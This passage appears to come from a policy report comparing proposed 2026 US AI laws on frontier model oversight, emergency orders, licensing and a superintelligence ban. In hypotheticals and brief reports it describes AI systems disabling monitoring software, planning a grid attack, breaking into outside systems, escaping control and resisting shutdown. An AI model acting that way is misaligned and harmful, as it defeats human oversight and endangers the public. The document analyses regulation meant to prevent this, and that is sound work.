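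The bill defines a developer as a person who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system. A literal reading might include individual engineers, though only the company could hand over the weights. The definition also seems to include a small firm that substantially modifies someone else's freely available model.

Hawley and Blumenthal present the programme partly as a way to find out what a permanent law should contain. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

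### The FRONTIER Act's plans and verifiers

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into groups by their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

| Developer | Size | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
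| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an auditor every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan and safeguards are adequate |

The safety plan works much as it does in California, except that an under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for it. A developer could still amend its plan, but not below the federal minimum. If that minimum were demanding, it would largely prevent companies from loosening their own rules when restraint becomes expensive. The under secretary has yet to write the regulations that would determine how demanding it is.

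The bill also narrows two gaps in the state laws. Its fines of up to $1 million a day would apply to every frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules, whatever its revenue, although a laboratory with plenty of investors and no revenue would still not need a safety plan. A developer would also have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.

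The annual auditor checks only whether a developer follows its plan. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the plan is good enough, as the policy newsletter Policy Gradients points out in a favourable analysis of the bill. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model would bring society $20 billion in benefits and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. If it instead has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, and the verifier values a life at $10 million, the expected loss is $80 billion and the model fails. If that chance is one in ten million, the expected loss is $8 billion and the model passes. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so two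 honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

A verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about any problems, and the verifier would judge whether that was enough. The bill contains no specific penalty for a developer that truthfully says it will do nothing. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

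The developer chooses and pays its verifier, so LawAI's objection to letting developers hire the organisations that judge them applies here too. As in Ball's scheme, the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that approved unsafe models. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a verifier has more to fear from losing its licence than from a lawsuit.

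### One training run under both bills

In this hypothetical example, each bill has been law for several years. A very large developer starts a training run on 1 March with 100,000 H100 chips and plans to use 3 × 10^26 operations. At the speed assumed earlier for these chips, the run passes 10^26 operations on 30 March and ends on 27 May. In June, staff begin to use the model for AI research. The company wants to release it in September.

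| Moment | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, in February | Cannot stop the run, though the developer's duty to take part in testing may begin when it takes steps to start the run | The run is illegal if the developer has not registered; an emergency order is possible but hard to justify for a model that does not exist yet |
| During training, March to May | Cannot stop the run | An emergency order can suspend it |
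| Internal use, from June | Cannot stop it, because the ban covers only access outside the developer's custody | An emergency order can suspend it |
| Release, in September | Illegal if the developer has not taken part in testing; bad results do not block it | The developer must publish a report; an emergency order can block the release |

Registration under the FRONTIER Act is a formality, as in New York and Illinois. The emergency order is the power that could stop a dangerous project. If the verifier finds on 8 June that the model has been disabling the software that monitors it and preparing to attack a power grid, the verifier has until 11 June to tell the commerce secretary.

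The secretary can then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The order ends no later than 45 days after the developer receives it. The developer has 10 days from receiving the order to request a hearing, where the secretary must disclose the evidence and bear the burden of proof. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.

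To keep the model suspended after 27 July, the secretary has to issue a final order with a written finding of the facts. The order would last 90 days, until 25 October if issued on the last possible day, and so would block the September release. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. An emergency order therefore expires unless the secretary keeps renewing it, unlike the prohibition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

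Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully broke it, or told others to, could also go to prison for up to ten years. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them continue, including cloud providers. An executive could not escape it by moving the model to a subsidiary. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's weights or outputs, so it could block the company's next training run before it began.

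A researcher could still resign and start a similar project at another developer, as long as the two companies were not working together. The secretary would then need a second order, with evidence about the second company's model. The FRONTIER Act applies to individuals who defy a particular order, but it does not restrict a line of research across all developers.

The word "imminent" limits the power further, because the bill defines an imminent risk as a present or impending one. That definition fits a model that is about to attack a power grid. It fits less well if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, or if the danger lies in a training run whose result nobody can predict. On Yudkowsky's assumptions, it might be too late by the time officials could prove that the risk was imminent. A rule requiring approval before training would not depend on officials noticing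 the danger in time.

A third proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after a serious incident, such as a loss of control. A company that ignored the order could owe up to $20 million a day.

### What the Constitution would allow

A stronger bill might require approval for every release, or make some AI research secret. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines both ideas and compares an approval system with the rules for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. A reactor needs separate permits for construction and operation, which might correspond to separate approvals for training a model and using it. Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous AI, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded,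 so their doubts about some of these restrictions deserve particular attention.

Free speech is the greatest obstacle. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms behind a model but probably not its weights. Their main precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who needed a licence under export law to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had developed as an academic project. A federal district court agreed with him that software could be speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, because it instructs a computer instead of communicating with people. Weights resemble object code in this respect. But the dispute never reached the Supreme Court, so the question remains open.

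Even if the First Amendment covers models, Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept an approval system with proper procedures. The Supreme Court described such procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case that required film censors to act quickly, bear the burden of proof and let a judge decide promptly. A bill could meet these requirements by applying only to the release of weights and access to the model, listing technical criteria and setting a short deadline for each decision.

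The FRONTIER Act meets some of these conditions, but its provisional orders might be vulnerable. No court could review one before the secretary issued a final order, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A bill that let a judge examine the evidence within a week or two would be less vulnerable.

Mandatory research secrecy would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher call it a "classic prior restraint", a ban on publication that courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publishing the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The judge in the Progressive case accepted such an argument about the hydrogen bomb, whose power was not in doubt. It would be difficult to show that a paper about a better training method posed a comparable threat. A careful statute would name a few narrow kinds of research, require evidence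 about each paper and give the researcher a quick appeal, but it might still fail. The two main bills avoid the problem because neither would make research secret.

The second constitutional issue is whether an agency has clear authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts do not let an agency claim a power of great economic or political importance from vague words in an old statute. Mark and Scher conclude that an approval system would need new legislation. Unclear authority was also the main legal doubt about the June order against Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would largely settle the matter because it expressly lets the commerce secretary suspend development, internal use and release.

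An agency with clear authority can still be slow. Mark and Scher worry that the ordinary federal rulemaking process, which requires public notice and comment, cannot keep up with AI. The FRONTIER Act would require that process and set a 180-day deadline for its first important rules. Congress could save time by writing the initial standards into the statute and letting the agency update them later. However, the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so if better methods produced dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

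Mark and Scher are least worried about due process, the right to fair treatment before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. They advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For example, a statute might give a developer the right to release a model once it has passed six listed tests. If the agency then refused, it would have to give the developer reasons and a hearing. The FRONTIER Act already requires both. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no procedure for a developer that disputes whether it has taken part in testing, though its sponsors could easily add one.

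### Whether to displace the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The sponsors argue in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that a single national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no preemption clause, so developers would have to obey both it and the state laws.

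It is unclear whether the word "new" covers laws that states have already passed. California could argue that the duties in SB 53 are not new. The sponsors evidently want to displace them, but a court might give more weight to the text than to a summary. If Congress wants to preempt existing laws, it should remove the word.

The sponsors' argument is fairly strong on duplicate paperwork. The federal bill imposes duties similar to those in the three state laws, usually with higher potential fines. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue developers under the federal law. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack could probably continue, at least where it relies on laws that apply to every business.

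Preemption is riskier if the federal regulator is weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, argues that the bill would create a weak one. The bill creates the position of under secretary in a definition and lets the commerce secretary fill it. It provides fees to pay for registration but no budget for writing the rules or reading the reports. California and Illinois could then have to give up their own requirements in favour of an office without the staff to enforce the federal ones.

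The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no time limit on preemption. A three-year limit would be a reasonable compromise. Developers would have one set of rules while the federal office got started, and the states would recover their powers if the office failed. Some companies would object that three years is too short to plan around, and opponents of preemption would reply that it is a long time in AI.

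The FRONTIER Act's predecessor was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. Its requirement to hire a licensed verifier would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Combining such a limit with permanent preemption would be a mistake, because states would be unable to require outside audits after the federal requirement ended. The June draft also protected whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act does not. California's protections for AI staff would probably remain in force, because they concern retaliation, which is not a subject the bill reserves for federal law.

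### The case against licensing

In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for a government power to block the deployment of dangerous models. This power would be stronger than the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because officials could act on test results. It would be narrower than the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which also covers training and internal use. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, by contrast, rejects mandatory licensing. The order binds federal agencies but not Congress, which could still require licences by statute if it had enough votes to override a veto.

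Opponents of licensing worry that it would protect companies that are already ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford lawyers and testing teams, while a delay of several months might ruin a smaller rival. An executive at a leading developer who asks for regulation may sincerely fear the technology and also benefit from the barrier.

The threshold answers part of this objection, because few small firms would need approval to train a model. At $2 an hour for each H100, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million in computing alone. The FRONTIER Act requires an audit only from companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. If the audit and paperwork cost $10 million a year, such a company could manage the burden. The objection applies more strongly to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which sets no minimum size for firms and covers those that substantially modify someone else's large model.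 Exempting modifications that use little computing power would help, although even a small modification can remove a model's safeguards.

Politicised approvals are a more serious danger. An official with the power to block a model could favour a political ally, punish a critic or demand concessions with no basis in statute. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could act even if the under secretary disagreed, and would choose the under secretary without a Senate vote.

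The FRONTIER Act includes safeguards that the June order against Anthropic lacked. The secretary would have to justify each order in writing, state the conditions that would end it and send it to Congress within three days. Final orders would be public, apart from redactions. The bill would also forbid every federal official, including the president, to use any other means to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

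These safeguards would not fully prevent a repeat of the June order. Lutnick was worried about foreign military intelligence using a model, which is not necessarily an imminent catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. A future secretary might therefore argue that export controls remained available. A provisional order could also last 45 days, more than twice as long as the June order, so a secretary could do just as much damage and withdraw the order before a court had reviewed the evidence. Earlier court review would reduce this danger and make the bill more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge.

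The remaining objection is that delay leads to deaths and financial losses. A model that helps to find medicines or repair insecure software does no good while it waits for approval, and regulators tend to worry more about the harm they allow than about the benefits they delay. If a month's delay costs society $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the delay is still worthwhile when it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A month of tests could achieve that for a model that might escape human control, but probably not for most models.

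This favours a narrow licence for the few most capable models, with a deadline for the agency, over a general licence for AI. It is also a reason to let testers block a release, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does not do. Without that power, testing still informs Congress and the public, but it takes up the developer's time without preventing the release that testers fear most.

### Prospects in December 2026

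By early December 2026, none of the three bills had become law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on introduction. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the House had also referred it to the science committee. A bill usually needs hearings and a committee vote before the full chamber considers it, and the end-of-year session leaves little time for either.

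Sponsors can sometimes avoid this by adding their text to a larger bill that Congress is more likely to pass, such as the annual defence bill. The testing programme already appears to be in one broader proposal, a draft from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office that also covers children's safety online. One part of the draft has section headings that match those of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. The new Democratic majorities will control the committees and decide which bills get hearings. Each of the three bills has a sponsor from each party, so none depends on one party. But Democrats may be reluctant to displace laws that Democratic governors signed in California, New York and Illinois, so preemption could become harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate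 to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a licensing bill, an override would need two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

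## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go much further than the testing and emergency bills. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence, and no authority could approve an exception. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. Some violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It is still in committee and is unlikely to pass.

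The sponsors published a one-page summary when they announced the bill. The version they introduced three weeks later seems to differ from the summary in how it defines superintelligence and in who could go to prison. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, published by Tom's Guide, gives the fullest press account of the introduced version's penalties.

### The ban, the pause and the new department

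The Act would ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing a superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide. The ban on development would apply even to a model that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act largely does not regulate. American companies also could not buy a superintelligence from a foreign developer, because the ban covers acquisition.

The pause appears to start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws and the other bills. It appears to forbid training, modifying, fine-tuning or newly deploying a model above that threshold. The sponsors' summary includes neither the threshold nor the list of forbidden acts, so both are less certain than the pause itself. At $2 an hour for each H100 chip, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford.

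Tom's Guide expects that the law would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, so people could presumably keep using models already released. But a ban on modifying those models could stop useful repairs. If someone found a way around a model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, the developer might need to fine-tune the model to fix this. The pause ought to have an exception for such repairs.

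The sponsors give no end date for the pause. It would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set up clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but those agencies already had staff and rules. An AI department would have to start nearly from nothing, so a pause of a year or more seems likely. A president who disliked the law could also prolong the pause by leaving the department unstaffed, or end it by appointing a secretary who quickly wrote lax rules.

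After the pause, the Act would place advanced AI under a licensing system. Companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute covered models, and its approval before deploying each one. The department could inspect models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. A developer without authorisation would have to wait for it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act officials would have to keep renewing an emergency order to stop a model.

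The sponsors promise a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the law. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Tom's Guide describes slightly different penalties in the introduced bill, under which a company could lose its authorisation to operate and the government could seize intellectual property and assets connected with the violation. These penalties would be simpler for federal officials to impose than dissolution, because companies usually get their charters from a state such as Delaware.

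Either penalty would be far more serious than the state fines. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of losing everything if it starts an illegal training run. Its expected loss is $5 billion, about 18 times the $270 million that a month's head start earned in the earlier example. Employees would also have a financial reason to stop an illegal project if it could wipe out their shares. In November 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's employees could protect their shares by defeating the board.

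Officials might hesitate to destroy a large company, though. After federal prosecutors indicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, its clients left and tens of thousands of people had to find other jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction in 2005. Penalties for individuals let prosecutors punish the people who made the decision without putting the company's other employees out of work.

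### Two definitions in three weeks

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, gave two tests for superintelligence, and a system that passed either would be illegal. One test compares the system's abilities with those of people, and the other concerns its power to take control from them. The press release of 23 September, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, changed both tests.

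| Version | Human-level test | Takeover test |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Release on introduction, 23 September | Exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains" | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

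Even on 3 September, the sponsors described the systems in question inconsistently. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release issued that day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence", while the summary also covered systems that only match it.

The later human-level test is narrower. Suppose a system equals typical professionals in 40 of 100 fields, beats them in 30 and does worse in the rest. It would be illegal under the September 3 summary because it matches or exceeds them in 70 fields, which is surely a broad range. It would be legal under the later version because it exceeds them in only 30. But neither version specifies which humans to use for the comparison. The same system might exceed average adults in 80 fields, which would make it illegal under the later version too.

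The earlier wording might have covered models already in use. In February 2026, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. That job requires many different skills, so a prosecutor could have argued that a model able to do it matched people across a broad range of tasks.

The 23 September wording reduces this problem but does not remove it. Models will probably exceed people in more and more fields, and the human-level test counts skills whether or not they are dangerous. A system that is better than most people at translation, accounting and chess could meet that test while posing little threat to anyone. American courts also strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to follow. A developer would have a decent argument that "most domains" is too vague, unless the bill lists the domains and sets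 a standard of comparison.

The takeover test is better aimed, because it concerns the harm that the sponsors fear, but it is hard to prove that a system meets it. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a LessWrong post written by a lawyer about a year before the bill, objects to proposals that define the forbidden technology as whatever could lead to human extinction. If only extinction can identify a forbidden system, the rule applies too late for anyone to enforce it.

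Read literally, the bill avoids this objection, since it makes a system illegal once it has the ability to disempower humanity, whether or not it has tried. In practice, a prosecutor would have to convince a jury that a system has an ability nobody has seen in use. Tests might show that a model can break into computers, copy itself and deceive its operators, but experts would still disagree about whether these skills are enough to overthrow a government.

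Other definitions have similar difficulties. In a television interview, Casar described superintelligence as AI that humans can't control or turn off, according to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. That is easy to understand, but people might not discover that they can't turn a system off until they try. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that a British bill presented by the MP Alex Sobel defines superintelligence partly by the ability to neutralise, circumvent or subvert human authorities. An advantage of Sobel's definition is that a merely skilful system would not meet it.

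According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition of artificial superintelligence combines long periods of autonomous operation, human-level cognition across most domains, and the potential for a system to modify itself to escape control. Imprecision is less serious in that bill because it uses the definition to decide what the government should study, and nobody faces prison because a system meets it.

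### Banning the steps before superintelligence

The lawyer's remedy is to ban "precursor" abilities that testers can measure before a disaster. She gives the examples of replicating autonomously, acquiring resources on a large scale and deceiving people systematically, but does not offer them as a finished proposal. She compares them with the figures in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

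The comparison is less exact than she suggests. Inspectors use those amounts to judge whether enough material for a bomb might be missing, and owning them is not in itself illegal. But her main point still holds, because an inspector can weigh plutonium long before anyone builds a weapon with it.

She also warns that policymakers will use compute thresholds because they are easy to measure, and that companies will then find ways around them. That is a real risk, but researchers know roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, and can find out only afterwards whether the model can replicate itself. Under a ban based on abilities, they therefore can't know in advance whether they may begin. It seems better to use compute to decide who needs permission to train, and tests of ability to decide whether the developer may continue or release the model.

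The bill appears to combine the pause with the later licensing system. The department would also monitor frontier AI for dangerous abilities throughout its development and use. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar considers it critical that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. He also pointed to a prohibition on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons.

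Sanders and Casar want the department to supervise the removal of abilities such as ignoring shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Some of these abilities already exist. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all got into outside systems without permission. Removing the ability to attack may be hard without making the models worse at defence, because finding a flaw and repairing it take the same skill. The department would probably have to accept controls on what a model does instead of proof that it can't attack anything.

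The criminal penalties would be clearer if the department decided which systems count as superintelligence. It could publish its tests, notify a developer whose model met them, and refer the case to prosecutors if the developer continued. That would not help with a model that became uncontrollable during training, so starting a large training run without authorisation should be a separate crime.

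### Three people and a prison sentence

According to both the September 3 summary and the later press release, "any person" who tries to violate or circumvent the rules could face up to 20 years in prison. Tom's Guide describes the introduced bill more narrowly, reporting that the prison sentence could apply to certain company decision-makers and to "unaffiliated individuals", if they recklessly violated the law.

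In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if she knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it. Under this rule, a prosecutor would only need to show that a researcher knew of a serious risk that her training run would produce a superintelligence and went ahead without a good reason. The researcher could not escape conviction just by saying that she did not know the run would produce one.

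Suppose the chief executive of a large developer reads in an internal report that the latest model outperforms the company's specialists in most fields and has twice disabled the software that monitors it. The safety team advises her to stop, but she orders a training run ten times larger without asking the department. The run produces a system that meets the definition. A conviction seems likely, because she is a decision-maker and the report proves that she knew of the risk.

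Her best defence would be that experts disagree. If several respected scientists had told her that the danger was imaginary, a jury might doubt that she ignored a risk she believed in. The rule also gives executives a reason not to order the tests, because an executive who never orders them has no such report in her files. Courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, but only if they already strongly suspected it. The law should therefore require the tests, so that failing to run them is also an offence.

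A research engineer at the same company writes the training code and starts the run because her manager tells her to. She is neither a decision-maker nor unaffiliated, so the 20-year sentence, as Tom's Guide describes it, would not apply to her. A prosecutor might charge her under the general federal laws against conspiracy or aiding a crime. She could answer that Congress left ordinary employees out on purpose. In *Gebardi v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors use conspiracy law against a participant whom the main statute did not punish.

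Sparing junior staff a sentence of this length is reasonable, because they have little say in the size of a training run and some would be witnesses against the people who decide it. A good definition of "decision-maker" would depend on authority over the run rather than job title, since the head of the team that trains the company's largest models may have more influence over the decision than most of its vice-presidents.

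If the engineer resigned, no other employer in the country could lawfully give her the forbidden work.

An independent researcher is more exposed than the engineer. She has no employer whose executives could take responsibility, which is presumably why the bill covers unaffiliated individuals directly. She could not afford to train a frontier model, but she might modify one. In 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, for anyone to download. Fine-tuning it with another 10^20 operations would take a single H100 about 70 hours and cost roughly $140.

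If the pause covers fine-tuning and counts the computing power used in the original training, this small project would be illegal, even if the researcher were studying how to make the model safer. A prosecutor would probably not charge her, but she could not be sure, and many hobbyists and academics would stop such work. It is also unclear whether a professor counts as unaffiliated if her university develops no advanced AI. An exemption for modifications that use little computing power, except those that deliberately remove safeguards, would protect most of these people.

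### The nuclear comparison

The 20-year maximum sentence is lower than the 25-year minimum for the main offence of unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, though the sponsors describe the penalties as similar.

The closest match is section 832 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which makes it a crime to wilfully take part in, or knowingly support, a nuclear weapons programme run by a foreign terrorist organisation or a state sponsor of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, the same as for individuals who wilfully violate the export controls.

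The comparison is therefore fair for the length of the sentence, but the required state of mind differs, since the nuclear crime and the export crime both require more than recklessness. The sponsors can defend this difference by pointing out that a developer might build a superintelligence without intending to, whereas nobody builds an atomic bomb by accident. But it means that someone who sincerely hoped to produce a harmless system could receive the same sentence as someone who helped terrorists get a bomb.

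### The supermarket president and the rats

American food and drug law goes further than the bill in one respect, because an executive can be guilty without being reckless. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He asked his subordinates to deal with the problem, but the inspectors found traces of rodents again when they returned.

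A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The prosecution had to prove only that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. It did not have to prove that he had meant to break the law or had personally done anything wrong. An executive who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence.

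Prosecutors rarely use this rule, but it can lead to prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an egg company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak.

A lawyer's proposal for AGI bans is similar. It would impose strict liability, which makes anyone who crosses a legal threshold liable whatever they knew or intended. This would suit AI in some ways, because executives could no longer gain by staying ignorant and prosecutors would not have to prove what experts believed.

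The *Park* rule does not suit a 20-year sentence. American courts generally assume that Congress wants proof of a guilty mind for serious crimes, and the rule is tolerable largely because a first offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year. Congress could combine the two approaches by making a responsible executive guilty of a misdemeanour if the company trained a large model without authorisation, and of a felony only if she was reckless. The company could be strictly liable for fines and forfeiture in both cases.

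### Ten years out of the industry

The bill also appears to bar some offenders from the AI industry for ten years, though the sponsors' summary and Tom's Guide do not mention this. It is unclear whether the bar would apply to ordinary employees or only to the executives and independent researchers who could go to prison. The drug industry has had a similar rule since 1992, which gives a good idea of how debarment works.

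Congress passed the drug rule, section 335a of title 21, after investigators found that makers of generic drugs had bribed FDA officials and submitted false data. The government must bar anyone a federal court convicts of a felony connected with the development or approval of a drug from ever again providing "services in any capacity" to a company that has a drug approved or an application pending. For certain lesser offences, it may bar someone for up to five years. It can also bar a senior manager who knew of a colleague's crime and failed to report it.

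The drug companies do most of the enforcement. Each must certify in its applications that it has not used a debarred person's services. A company that knowingly employs a debarred person can owe a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and the person can owe up to $250,000. A debarred chemist can't return to a drug company as a consultant, or probably even as an accountant, but she can teach chemistry or work for a paint company.

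In *Bae v. Shalala* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld a lifetime bar on a former drug company president who had given money to an FDA official before the debarment law existed. It did so because it regarded debarment as a way to protect the public, not as additional punishment. Congress could probably defend an AI bar on the same grounds.

A licensing system would make such a bar fairly easy to administer. The Department of Artificial Intelligence would know which companies had authorisation to develop advanced models, and could require each to certify that it employed no debarred people. A ten-year bar would be shorter than the lifetime bar for drug felonies, but AI changes so quickly that a researcher might have little useful expertise left when it ended.

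Debarment seems more suitable for the research engineer than prison. If she knowingly helped with an illegal training run, a bar would keep her skills out of the industry without taking away her freedom, and it would apply at every authorised company. Debarment also needs safeguards. The lifetime drug bar requires a criminal conviction, and the government must offer a hearing on disputed facts before imposing the bar. Without similar rules, an official could bar a researcher for criticising the department, much as Oppenheimer's opponents used his security clearance against him.

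A bar would have little effect on someone who moved abroad. The summaries of the bill mention nothing like the export rules for US persons, which apply to Americans even when they work for foreign employers. Congress could add such a provision, although an American could escape it by changing citizenship, as Gerald Yin did with the chip rule.

### Supporters and opponents

Sanders and Casar present the bill partly as a way to hold companies to promises they have already made. Sanders's office cites promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if they could no longer operate their technology safely. It also cites Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause. The office says none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises.

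That is too harsh on OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both paused some training by the time of the announcement. But Anthropic had withdrawn the promise that the sponsors quote, and each company chose how long its pause would last, a choice the bill would take away. Casar also complains that AI is less regulated than the average food truck.

Several AI company employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

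These endorsements carry some weight because the signatories know the technology and would lose work or money if the bill passed. But the endorsements don't show what most of the signatories' colleagues think. They are also consistent with the two-firm game, in which a person can keep working on something dangerous and still want a law that stops everyone at once.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually argues for light regulation of technology, opposes the bill. Trump also opposes restricting superintelligence. In a speech to the United Nations the day before the sponsors introduced the bill, he promised to encourage it, "not rein it in", Common Dreams reported. He also told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, apparently unaware that researchers use the term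 more narrowly. If that usage spreads, it will be even more important for a statute to define the term precisely.

A more substantial objection is that the ban is permanent. If researchers learned how to control a superintelligence, it might help to cure diseases or end poverty, but nobody could build one until Congress repealed the law. A very demanding licence would stop the same projects today and leave a way to approve a safe one later. But companies would press the agency for approval year after year, whereas under a ban they would have to persuade Congress in public. The 2022 chip controls show how much an agency can weaken a rule by granting licences.

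Whether someone prefers the permanent ban or licensing alone probably depends on how likely they think a mistaken approval is and how bad they think it would be. If a single mistake is fatal, as Yudkowsky assumes, the permanent ban is clearly better. For someone who thinks the danger is moderate and the benefits are large, the licensing half of the bill would be enough.

Neither half would stop a developer in China or any other country. The bill therefore makes it US policy to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent anyone in the world from building a superintelligence.

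## A draft treaty that restricts AI research

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could not by itself stop foreign developers, and opponents of strict AI laws cite this as a reason not to pass them. On 15 September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, as Qi reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Even Dario Amodei, who wants to slow down, told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused, according to *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

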